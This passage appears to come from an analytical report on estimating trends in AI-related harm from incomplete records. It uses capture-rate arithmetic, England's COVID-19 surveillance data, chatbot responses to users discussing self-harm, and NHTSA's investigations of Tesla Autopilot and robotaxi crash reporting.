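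It is also unsafe to estimate the number of missing actions and then assume they were harmful as often as the recorded ones. In the worked example, if 5% of the 312 recorded actions did harm, the same rate would add only 0.4 expected harmful actions for the 8 missing ones. But an agent that deletes or overwrites data may both do more damage and leave less evidence in the final state, so the missing actions could be much worse than average. Reviewers cannot check whether they were, because none of the 8 was recorded.

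Analysts still have to convert the corrected count of actions into a count of harm events, using a written definition, because one fraud may take fifty tool calls while a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user without making any.

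## When incomplete records still show the trend

A developer may be able to tell whether harm is rising even if it doesn't know how much harm its telemetry misses. A trend is the ratio of counts from two periods, and if telemetry misses the same share of harm in both, the missed share doesn't affect the ratio.

### Why a steady capture rate cancels

Since confirmed events equal harm events times the capture rate, dividing the later period by the earlier one gives

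**later records ÷ earlier records = (later harm ÷ earlier harm) × (later capture rate ÷ earlier capture rate)**

If the capture rate hasn't changed, the last term is 1 and records grow as fast as harm, apart from chance variation. This holds whether the rate is 2% or 60%.

Fraud figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues are an example. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025, a rise of nearly half. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Scaling up by that rate gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025, also a rise of nearly half. But if the share of victims who complain had risen from 4.8% to 7.1% between the two years, the number of victims would not have risen.

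A falling capture rate can also hide a rise in harm. Suppose harm grows by 20%, from 1,000 events to 1,200, while the capture rate falls from 20% to 15%. Records then fall from 200 to 180, so harm appears to have fallen by 10%. If the capture rate had fallen only to 16.7%, the number of records would have stayed flat.

The relative change in the capture rate determines how much a trend is distorted, so trends, like totals, are least reliable where telemetry captures little. Small losses also compound, because the capture rate is the product of the rates at four stages. If each stage lets through 5% less than before, the capture rate falls by about 19%.

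A count of unreviewed flags can track the trend in harm only if the classifier's precision also stays steady, because changing the classifier's threshold can change the number of flags even when the amount of harm stays the same.

### England's COVID-19 count in 2022

Capture rates can change quickly. England's official count of COVID-19 cases depended on people taking tests, in the health service or in the community. The Office for National Statistics also swabbed people in randomly chosen households, whether or not they felt ill. In *Did COVID-19 surveillance system sensitivity change after Omicron?*, Brainard et al. (2025) divided the official count and several other records by the survey's estimate of new infections.

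| Dominant variant | Official cases ÷ new infections | Hospital admissions ÷ new infections |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (September to mid-December 2021) | 42.5% | 0.87% |
| Omicron BA.1 (to late February 2022) | 30.4% | 0.55% |
| Omicron BA.2 (to early June 2022) | 8.9% | 0.48% |

These are medians of daily figures. Between the first period and the last, the share of infections that the official count captured fell by almost four fifths, so the same number of reported cases would have meant nearly five times as many infections.

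Free tests ended for most people in England on 1 April 2022, with exceptions such as hospital patients and people eligible for antiviral treatment (*Changes to COVID-19 testing in England from 1 April*). But the capture rate had already begun to fall. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* compared official cases with a second random survey, REACT-1, and found that the two matched least closely from September 2021 to March 2022. Brainard et al. suggest that fewer people chose to get tested, and that vaccination and earlier infections made the illness milder.

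The rules for counting cases changed too. According to *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022*, people who tested positive at home no longer had to take a confirmatory laboratory test, and it was unclear how many reported their home results. On 31 January, the official count also began including reinfections, which would have raised it. Because so many changes overlapped, a single correction at 1 April would not have fixed the series.

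Infections did fall that April. ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2022) estimated that 7.60% of people in private households in England had the virus in the week ending 2 April, 5.90% two weeks later and 2.91% by the end of the month. Any fall in official cases was therefore at least partly real, but the official count alone couldn't show how much of it was. If the capture rate had halved over the month, a fall of about 60% in infections would have looked like a fall of about 80% in official cases.

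A record that misses nearly everything can be a better guide to when a problem is growing than a more complete one. Hospital admissions captured less than 1% of infections, but they followed the rises and falls better than official cases did. Brainard et al. measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two series put all the days in the same order from lowest to highest. The correlation with the survey's estimate of how many people were currently infected was 0.91 for hospital admissions and 0.57 for official cases.

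But a high correlation doesn't mean that the capture rate was constant. Admissions per infection fell by about 45% between the Delta and BA.2 periods, so anyone who used admissions to compare infections in the two periods would have underestimated the ratio of BA.2-period to Delta-period infections by about 45%.

### When the mix of harm changes

The overall capture rate can change even when the rate within each group stays constant. Suppose a developer's telemetry captures 40% of the harm in its chat app and 10% of the harm its agents do, and neither rate changes. If chat accounts for 80% of the harm in the first year and half in the second, with agents accounting for the rest, the overall capture rate falls from 34% to 25%.

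| | Harm, year 1 | Records, year 1 | Harm, year 2 | Records, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | 320 | 500 | 200 |
| Agents | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 250 |

The overall capture rate drops from 34% to 25%, so records fall by 26% even though the total amount of harm is the same. The records for each product still show the correct trend. Chat records and chat harm both fall by 37.5%, and agent records and agent harm both grow to 2.5 times their earlier levels.

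Capture rates can also be equal across products but change over time. If telemetry captured 34% of the harm in both products in the first year and 25% in the second, records would again fall by 26%, but the trend within each product would also be wrong, so splitting the records by product would not help.

To correct the total for a changing mix, the developer needs only the ratio between the two capture rates. In the example, telemetry captures chat harm at four times the rate of agent harm, so each agent record should count four times. That gives 320 + 80 = 400 in the first year and 200 + 200 = 400 in the second, which correctly shows no change. The result would be the same if the rates were 20% and 5%. To estimate the amount of harm in each year, the developer would still need the actual capture rate for each stratum.

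Uncorrected records can still show whether total harm rose or fell. If each product's capture rate is steady and recorded harm rises in every product, total harm must have risen, even if the mix of products changed. A changing mix can make the recorded total move in the wrong direction only when harm rises in some products and falls in others. The same problem can arise within a product, for example if agents move from writing code to sending emails and telemetry captures less of the harm done by email.

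A steady average can also hide changes that offset each other. The average share of connected vehicles across 11 US states was almost the same in August 2020 and August 2021, but the share on particular roads may still have changed. In their study of migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean, Zens and Sigman estimate that an incident's overall chance of being recorded stayed fairly stable from 2014 to 2025. Further analysis suggested that large incidents had become more likely to be recorded, but that incidents had also become smaller, and small ones are harder to detect. The average number of recorded deaths per incident fell from almost 20 in 2014 to fewer than 5 in 2025.

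When a change in the mix of incidents offsets a change in capture rates, the total can show the correct trend even though the trend for large incidents is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in each of two periods. In the first, half are large, and the records capture 70% of the large incidents and 60% of the small ones. In the second, a quarter are large, and the records capture 80% of the large incidents and 60% of the small ones. The records capture 650 incidents in each period, correctly showing no change in the total. But recorded large incidents fall by 43%, from 350 to 200, while actual large incidents fall by 50%, from 500 to 250.

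The evidence for this balance is tentative. Zens and Sigman's model assumes that each type of incident keeps the same chance of detection throughout and that only the mix of types changes, so any improvement in surveillance appears in the model as a change in the mix. The main source of reports also changed, from news media in 2014 and 2015 to the UN and other international bodies later. After 2017, the team that compiles the records gained more dedicated staff and began to receive reports from Libya.

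### Dividing by logged use

Sometimes the capture rate falls because the developer keeps fewer logs, not because it has become worse at finding harm in them. Suppose 10 million conversations a year contain 1,000 harm events, and the developer confirms half of the harm in the logs it keeps. It keeps 90% of conversations in the first year but 60% in the second, because many business customers sign agreements that forbid storage. Confirmed events fall from 450 to 300, but logged conversations fall from 9 million to 6 million, so there are 50 confirmed events per million logged conversations in both years.

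**confirmed harm per logged use = (all harm × share logged × share of logged harm confirmed) ÷ (all use × share logged)**

The share logged cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The result is 50 per million, half the true rate of 100, because the developer confirms only half of the logged harm, but the trend is right. If billing records show that there were 10 million conversations in each year, the developer can conclude that total harm was flat.

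Dividing confirmed events by logged use works only if the lost conversations were about as harmful as the ones the developer kept. Suppose the 3 million conversations that dropped out of the logs had contained half of the logged harm. Confirmed events would fall to 225, or 37.5 per million logged conversations, and harm per use would seem to have fallen by a quarter. Dividing by logged use also doesn't correct for a classifier that gets better or worse at finding harm, because that changes the number of confirmed events but not the number of logged conversations.

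A ratio can be more misleading than a raw count when coverage falls only in the denominator. Between the Delta and BA.2 periods in the COVID-19 data, hospital admissions nearly halved as a share of the infections that the survey estimated, but rose from 2.1% to 7.1% of official cases. An analyst with only the admissions and official case counts might have concluded that the virus had become more than three times as likely to put people in hospital. A developer would create the same false trend if it stopped storing ordinary conversations but kept every flagged one.

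### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues built a framework for judging trends in AI harm from public data. It compares use and harm per use across two periods. Harm is "escalating" if both rise and "receding" if both fall. If use rises while harm per use falls, it is "mitigating", and if use falls while harm per use rises, it is "concentrating". A case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak or either trend is flat. Total harm can grow even when the trend is "mitigating", as in their study of US chatbot users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

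| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot replied badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with bad replies | 60% | 33% |

The researchers started from published counts of ChatGPT's weekly users and used web-traffic shares to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week. That number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI estimated from ChatGPT traffic in October 2025. They also assumed that chatbots replied badly in 60% of those conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

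Mengesha and colleagues say the trend holds if measurement stayed consistent. However, the 0.15% figure comes from a single measurement, which they applied to both years. It can't affect harm per use, because it multiplies both the number of conversations and the number of bad replies, but it does affect total harm. If 0.25% of users had such conversations in 2024, there would have been 4 million with bad replies in both years and no rise.

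The fall in harm per use therefore comes entirely from the assumed shares of bad replies. Mengesha and colleagues based these on OpenAI's tests, which used conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. If every share is off by the same factor, the percentage fall is still right. But the improvement may also have been smaller than the 87% fall they assumed, from 60% to 8%. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm for OpenAI found only 52% fewer bad ones from the October 2025 model than from the older GPT-4o.

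The fall in harm per use is more certain than its size. If bad replies fell by only 52% from August 2025 onwards, there would have been about 5 million in 2025 instead of 4 million, and harm per use would have fallen by about 30% instead of about 45%. The result is nearly the same if ChatGPT improved as much as Mengesha and colleagues assumed but other companies' chatbots did not improve at all. With both changes, harm per use still falls, but by less than 20%.

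Annual totals also don't show changes within each year. Under the paper's assumptions, chatbots replied badly in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The yearly total still rose by two thirds because the weekly rate reached roughly 150,000 by July 2025, before the assumed improvement. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

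They give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To get these weights, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within roughly those limits. Harm per use fell while use rose in about 82% of the draws, and harm per use rose in about 14%. The weight for "mitigating" is lower than 82% because the method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the resulting 68% or so between "mitigating" and "escalating", and assigns the remaining 32% or so to "unclassifiable".

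The draws also treat the errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated both from the same user numbers and the same 0.15%. Errors in those inputs would largely cancel in harm per use. The main uncertainty is about the replies, and the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements, so the 58.6% isn't a measured probability.

A comparison of 2025 with 2026 could be harder. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools change. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds that OpenAI's new tests for emotional reliance and mental health may change too. In May 2026, OpenAI described changes that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. If the company also began to count such cases in its estimates, the 0.15% figure could rise even if users had not changed.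 To distinguish a change in counting from a change in users, OpenAI would have to apply its 2025 definitions to a sample of 2026 conversations.

### Adding drift to the margin of error

Suppose confirmed events rise from 400 to 460, or 15%. Even with a constant capture rate, some of that could be chance. If events occur independently, the 95% range for the ratio of the two counts is

**(460 ÷ 400) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/400 + 1/460))**

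which gives a change of between +0.6% and +31.5%. The rise only just clears zero.

Now suppose the capture rate may have drifted by up to 10% in either direction, for example from 20% to anywhere between 18% and 22%. If it rose by 10%, better detection produced some of the extra records, and the low end of the range becomes 1.006 ÷ 1.1, a fall of about 9%. If it fell by 10%, the high end becomes 1.315 ÷ 0.9, a rise of about 46%. Since the range now includes both, the developer can no longer say whether harm rose or fell.

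More data reduces the noise but not the drift. If the count rises from 40,000 events to 46,000, chance alone gives a range of about +13% to +17% for the increase, but allowing for the same drift widens it to between +3% and +30%. A large company can therefore count events very precisely and still know little about the size of the trend.

The calculation also assumes that each record is a separate event. If one campaign tends to produce five records at a time, the 95% range for the rise from 400 to 460 is about −15% to +55%, before allowing for drift.

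A developer could support the 10% limit by measuring the capture rate in both periods, but small samples give imprecise estimates. With a capture rate of 23% and 200 verified harm events in each period, the measured ratio of the two rates could easily be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.43 even if the true rate hadn't changed. Reducing the margin to about 10% takes nearly 2,600 verified events in each period.

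If the 10% is a 95% margin from such measurements rather than a hard limit, adding the two errors in full overstates the uncertainty, because both are unlikely to be at their worst at once. Treating them as independent gives a range of about −3% to +36%, which still includes no change.

### Keeping records comparable

When a developer replaces a classifier, it can measure the effect with much less work by running the old and new versions on the same conversations. Because the same harm is present for both, the ratio of their confirmed events is the ratio of their capture rates, and the developer doesn't need to know either rate. Suppose that in the month of the changeover the old classifier finds 100 real harm events and the new one finds 150. The new classifier captures 1.5 times as much. If it finds 165 events in a month a year later, that is equivalent to 110 from the old classifier, so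 harm has risen by 10%, not the 65% given by comparing 165 with 100.

The 95% range for the factor of 1.5 is about 1.3 to 1.7. Two separate samples with the same counts would give a range of about 1.2 to 1.9. Comparing the classifiers on the same conversations is more precise because the error comes only from the 70 events that one classifier found and the other missed, not from the 90 that both found. The same reviewers should check both sets of flags without knowing which classifier raised them. If the developer still has old logs, it can also run the new classifier on them and recalculate the earlier counts.

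The factor can go out of date because it reflects the mix of harm in the month of the comparison. The developer should therefore calculate it separately for each product where there are enough events. The factor also covers only the flagging stage, so it doesn't measure changes in how many logs the developer keeps. Keeping the old classifier permanently wouldn't guarantee a steady capture rate either, because fraudsters can learn to avoid it. The developer has to repeat the full calibration against an outside sample at regular intervals and after any large change in its products, storage rules or definitions.

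If the old and new methods never overlapped, the developer should mark a break and start a new series. In April 2022, the UK Health Security Agency announced that its weekly report would focus on Pillar 1 data, which mostly excluded community tests (UKHSA, 2022). Halford, Nash and colleagues, in *Understanding reported COVID-19 cases in England following changes to testing*, also separated Pillar 1 from Pillar 2 cases when they described the months around the end of free tests. Readers could then avoid comparing Pillar 1 counts with counts that included community tests.

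A break is harder to spot when the organisations supplying the data change. Mengesha and colleagues examined financial-sector breaches in annual reports by Verizon, a US telecoms company. Recorded breaches at large organisations fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 the following year, while the total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most records in both years gave no size for the organisation, and the firms and agencies that send Verizon data change from year to year. They attributed the fall to noise and changes in who contributed data, and rated the trend in AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms "unclassifiable".

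Independent measurements also have to continue for as long as anyone wants to use the trend. REACT-1 stopped in spring 2022 because the government had decided to stop funding it, according to a comment published by the Science Media Centre. ONS then produced no estimates of new infections from 20 June to 19 November, and Brainard et al. had to end their comparison on 19 June.

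## Driver-assistance crashes as a test of the method

When a car driven by an AI system crashes, police, hospitals and insurers may record the harm without the manufacturer's help. Investigators could check the manufacturer's telemetry against those records.

Tesla's Autopilot, a well-documented case, adjusts the car's speed to the traffic and steers within a lane, while the driver is supposed to supervise at all times. A workable definition of a harm event would be a police-reported crash on a public road with Autopilot engaged at impact or shortly before. The capture rate would be the share of these crashes that Tesla's telemetry recorded as Autopilot crashes.

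### How carmakers learn of crashes

A connected car may transmit an alert when it crashes. Otherwise, the carmaker has to hear about the crash from an owner who complains or files a claim, a dealer who sends a field report, a lawyer, a journalist or a crash investigator.

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes they learn about. It covers both driver-assistance systems, which need a supervising driver, and fully automated vehicles. A company must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the company having notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*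 (2026) defines notice to include information from any source, even if the company hasn't verified it.

Companies don't have to report crashes they never hear about. They most often learned of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes they reported through telemetry and customers' complaints or claims, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). They gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of these crashes. Telemetry can show that an airbag went off without showing whether anyone was hurt.

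Some companies collect telemetry that isn't designed to detect crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when federal investigators contacted it. Ford had telemetry for evaluating BlueCruise, but had not designed it to send crash data. If Ford then reported both crashes, they would count as captured in a rate based on its reports, but not in one based on its telemetry.

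### The 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Its staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). They studied evidence such as video, data recorders and logs for 446 of the crashes. They relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the other 510, which came from reports under the General Order, though they had video and logs for some.

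| Finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little data to decide | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system | 75 |
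| Other | 37 |

NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, which contain 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal. These are 49% of the 956 crashes, but that share doesn't measure the precision of Tesla's telemetry, because the 956 came from several sources and NHTSA was looking for a particular defect. Under a definition that ignores fault, the 165 crashes caused by other vehicles might also count, raising the share to as much as 66%.

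The sources also overlapped. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes 259 of the 467 crashes to the manufacturer and 421 to General Order reports or the media, so at least 213 crashes were in both groups. Treating the groups as independent lists would give a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of at most about 512 crashes in total, which would mean NHTSA had found more than 90% of them. But Tesla supplied much of the information in both groups, so a crash that Tesla never heard about would probably be missing from both.

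NHTSA found that "Tesla is not aware of every crash involving Autopilot even for severe crashes". A car can send an alert only if it has a mobile signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tightener or a hood mechanism that protects pedestrians.

A vehicle may therefore send no data after a minor crash, because no device goes off, or after a very violent one, because the antenna breaks. The capture rate might rise with severity and then fall among the worst crashes, so investigators would need more than two severity levels to detect the pattern.

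NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through its telemetry. The agency didn't publish how many there were. That count would have been a first step towards a capture rate.

### Why 18% is not a capture rate

To show how limited Tesla's crash data was, NHTSA examined national crash records for 2021 and found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment. That figure describes police-reported crashes nationwide, and NHTSA didn't measure what share of Autopilot crashes Tesla captures.

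The 18% figure covers cars of every make, almost all driven without Autopilot. Drivers often use Autopilot at high speed, so its crashes could be more violent than average and set off airbags more often. Seat-belt tighteners and the hood mechanism also trigger Tesla's telemetry, which would raise its capture rate, while lost signals and broken antennas would lower it. Most importantly, NHTSA didn't look up individual police-reported crashes in Tesla's telemetry.

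These differences could change the estimated number of crashes severalfold. Suppose telemetry captures 90% of the crashes that set off a device, and no others. If 18% of police-reported Autopilot crashes set one off, the capture rate is about 16%, and 500 recorded crashes imply a total of about 3,100. If 60% do, the capture rate is 54% and the total is about 930.

Even a correct figure for the share of police-reported crashes in which airbags deployed would leave out many other crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. If exactly half were unreported and none of those set off an airbag, airbags would have deployed in about 9% of all crashes.

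NHTSA notes that Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment. Deployments are a reasonable event to count because the car can detect them without anyone having to judge how serious the crash was. A count defined this way correctly excludes a car-park scrape, but it is wrong if it misses a deployment because the car's antenna broke.

The resulting rate can't be compared with a rate for all police-reported crashes. If deployments occur in 18% of those crashes, a company that counted only deployments would appear to have 82% fewer crashes than an equally safe company that counted them all. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety data for Full Self-Driving.

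### Linking police records to telemetry

A study that matched police reports to telemetry could replace the 18% with a measured capture rate. Investigators would draw a random sample of police-reported Tesla crashes and look up each one in Tesla's telemetry by vehicle identification number and date. They would also have to find out whether Autopilot was on. The police may not know, so for crashes that telemetry missed, investigators would need to recover data from the car.

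Suppose they establish that Autopilot was engaged in 100 of the crashes, and that telemetry had recorded 35 of those. The capture rate is 35%, with a 95% range of about 26% to 45%. They could then separate the crashes by whether a pyrotechnic device went off:

| | Autopilot crashes in police files | Recorded in telemetry | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device went off | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| No device went off | 70 | 7 | 10% |
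| All | 100 | 35 | 35% |

With these invented numbers, Tesla would count nearly all of its crashes with a deployment but only about a tenth of the others. Neither share can be calculated from NHTSA's 18%.

The study would have two main weaknesses. Some cars would have no usable data, just as NHTSA couldn't classify 131 of its 956 crashes. Police files also underrepresent minor crashes, as the French injury records showed. If telemetry misses minor crashes too, the 35% would be too high for Autopilot crashes in general.

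Tesla or NHTSA could do the matching more easily than outsiders could. The public version of the General Order data omits the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and gives the month of a crash but not the day. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash. Outsiders can still identify some crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that added three crashes to the list that November.

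### When reports include too much

Fully automated vehicles have the opposite problem, because their operators usually have detailed sensor data and, until June 2025, had to report even trivial contact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tried to make these reports comparable with the crashes that human drivers report to police.

Teoh and colleagues, who work at IIHS, started with reports from July 2021 to December 2024:

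| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records that companies filed | 1,692 |
| After removing duplicates | 977 |
| After removing incidents that were off public roads, not really crashes or without the automation engaged, and two with inadequate descriptions | 736 |
| Possibly serious enough for a person to report to police | 159 |

IIHS (2026) summarised the last two steps in a letter to NHTSA. The researchers excluded 25% of the unique reports and judged 78% of the rest to be less severe than the crashes people typically report to police. In one discarded incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

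The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They ignored the cost of the vehicle's exposed sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them and a light knock can ruin them. Their judgements were subjective but consistent with how often the records mentioned police involvement, which was in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

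The choice of which crashes to count can reverse a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's vehicles drove about 50 million miles during the study period without a human driver. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
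| Reportable or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, and the other two rates can be calculated from their counts. The first row compares almost every bump with only the human crashes reported to the police. The middle row is a much fairer comparison, but it depends on the researchers' guesses about which crashes people would report.

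Comparisons involving Tesla's robotaxis can have the same fault. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares 14 federally reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for its average driver. The comparison is valid only if Tesla's "minor collisions" include crashes as slight as those in the federal reports. If just 3 of the 14 met Tesla's standard, the robotaxis' rate would be one per 267,000 miles, slightly lower than the average driver's.

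### Why the best-instrumented company can look worst

Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable driver-assistance crashes over the same number of miles. One has good telemetry and learns of 800, while the other waits for customers to complain and learns of 100. Both report every crash they know about, yet the first appears eight times as dangerous. If the second company improved its telemetry, its record would seem to get worse.

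NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a customer may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on, and that a car with limited data recording may offer no other evidence. Most of the other companies that NHTSA questioned during the Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers' claims, so their report counts weren't comparable with Tesla's.

NHTSA concluded, however, that unequal telemetry did not fully account for the difference between Tesla's crash reports and those of other makers. To find a defect, the agency looked at how individual crashes happened as well as at counts, including how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Better telemetry can explain why NHTSA received more reports of a company's crashes, but not why the drivers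 in those crashes failed to react.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies to identify and report crashes if they have the technical ability to monitor their cars. This would reduce the advantage companies gain by not looking for crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the existing definition of notice.

### Late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these reports. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

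A reporting backlog can create a false trend. Suppose there are 100 crashes in each of three quarters, but a fault delays 30 reports from each of the first two quarters until the third. Counting by filing date gives 70, 70 and 160. Counting by crash date gives 70 for each of the first two quarters until the delayed reports arrive, and then the correct 100 for all three.

NHTSA's follow-up questions suggest several places where reports could have gone missing. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla about its history of system outages, faulty communication modules in cars, and data sets that its reporting process had overlooked. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching the old data; if not, the counts for past years could still rise.

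The agency also used outside information. A newspaper had covered a crash that killed four people, and the agency asked why Tesla had not reported it. It also asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges a crash that Tesla's telemetry doesn't confirm. This second question matters for measuring capture because complaints no longer provide an independent check if a company dismisses the ones its telemetry can't corroborate.

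Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. The audit still appears to be open. In January 2026, CBT News listed the inquiry into delayed reports among Tesla's active federal investigations, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a result since.

### Crashes that Tesla could not label

The company can also receive telemetry without anyone recognising what it contains. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving could cope with glare, dust and other conditions that impair its cameras. The agency started with four crashes and had identified nine, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026.

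According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla told the agency about "internal data and labeling limitations" that had prevented the company from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it was examining.

A better antenna wouldn't recover crashes lost in this way, because the failure happens after the data arrives. The equivalent for chat logs is a failure at the flagging stage. If the problem affected only parts of the period, a later rise in recorded crashes might reflect better labels.

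The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. One of the seven General Order reports in the visibility investigation is also on the audit's list of potentially late reports.

NHTSA estimates that the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency requested more information in July 2026, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete parts of its answer. The count of nine therefore includes only the crashes that NHTSA had identified by March, and the true number could be higher.

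### The new thresholds of June 2025

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a vulnerable road user or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow-away alone no longer counts and the crash must involve striking the vulnerable road user |
| Fully automated, minor crashes | Almost any contact or damage | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or a crash in which the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |
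| Several companies involved in one crash | Each could have to report it | Generally only one reports, unless they have different information |

Each of these changes could reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer. Removing duplicates alone cut IIHS's sample by 42%, from 1,692 records to 977. A comparison of raw totals from 2024 and 2026 would therefore reflect changes in reporting as well as any change in crashes.

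An analyst could reduce the break by applying the new rules to the old reports. The analyst would merge duplicates, drop driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and estimate which minor crashes caused more than $1,000 of damage. The last step would be the hardest, because many reports describe the damage only as "minor". An analyst couldn't apply the old rules to the new data, because companies no longer have to report many of the minor crashes.

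NHTSA left some definitions unchanged, including the 30-second window, partly because significant changes could make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

### What crashes have that chats lack

A crash happens at a specific time and place and usually leaves damage, and the car may hold a recording of the last few seconds. So investigators can often establish that a crash happened even if the manufacturer received no data from the car. A loss caused by a chatbot's bad advice may come months after the advice and leave no such evidence.

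Police, hospitals and insurers also record crashes for their own reasons. Their records often omit whether Autopilot was on, but they identify a vehicle to check. A police report of a fraud may not identify the chatbot or the account that the criminal used.

Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, although outsiders don't always know how many miles a company's vehicles have driven. Tesla uses telemetry to total its fleet's mileage, and federal statistics estimate how far people drive. But the General Order doesn't require companies to report miles, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to add that requirement. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the institute couldn't calculate crash rates for the others.

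Even a large increase in crash reports is hard to interpret without data on miles driven. Companies reported 367 driver-assistance crashes that occurred between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, or about 420 a year. NHTSA now expects about 3,700 initial reports a year, nearly nine times as many, even though companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed away. Many more cars now have these systems, so the risk per mile could have risen or fallen.

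Some miles are also more dangerous than others. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures. They couldn't adjust for every difference. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes. The problem is harder for a developer that divides harm by the number of conversations, because a conversation may be anything from a request for a recipe to months of messages from someone in crisis.
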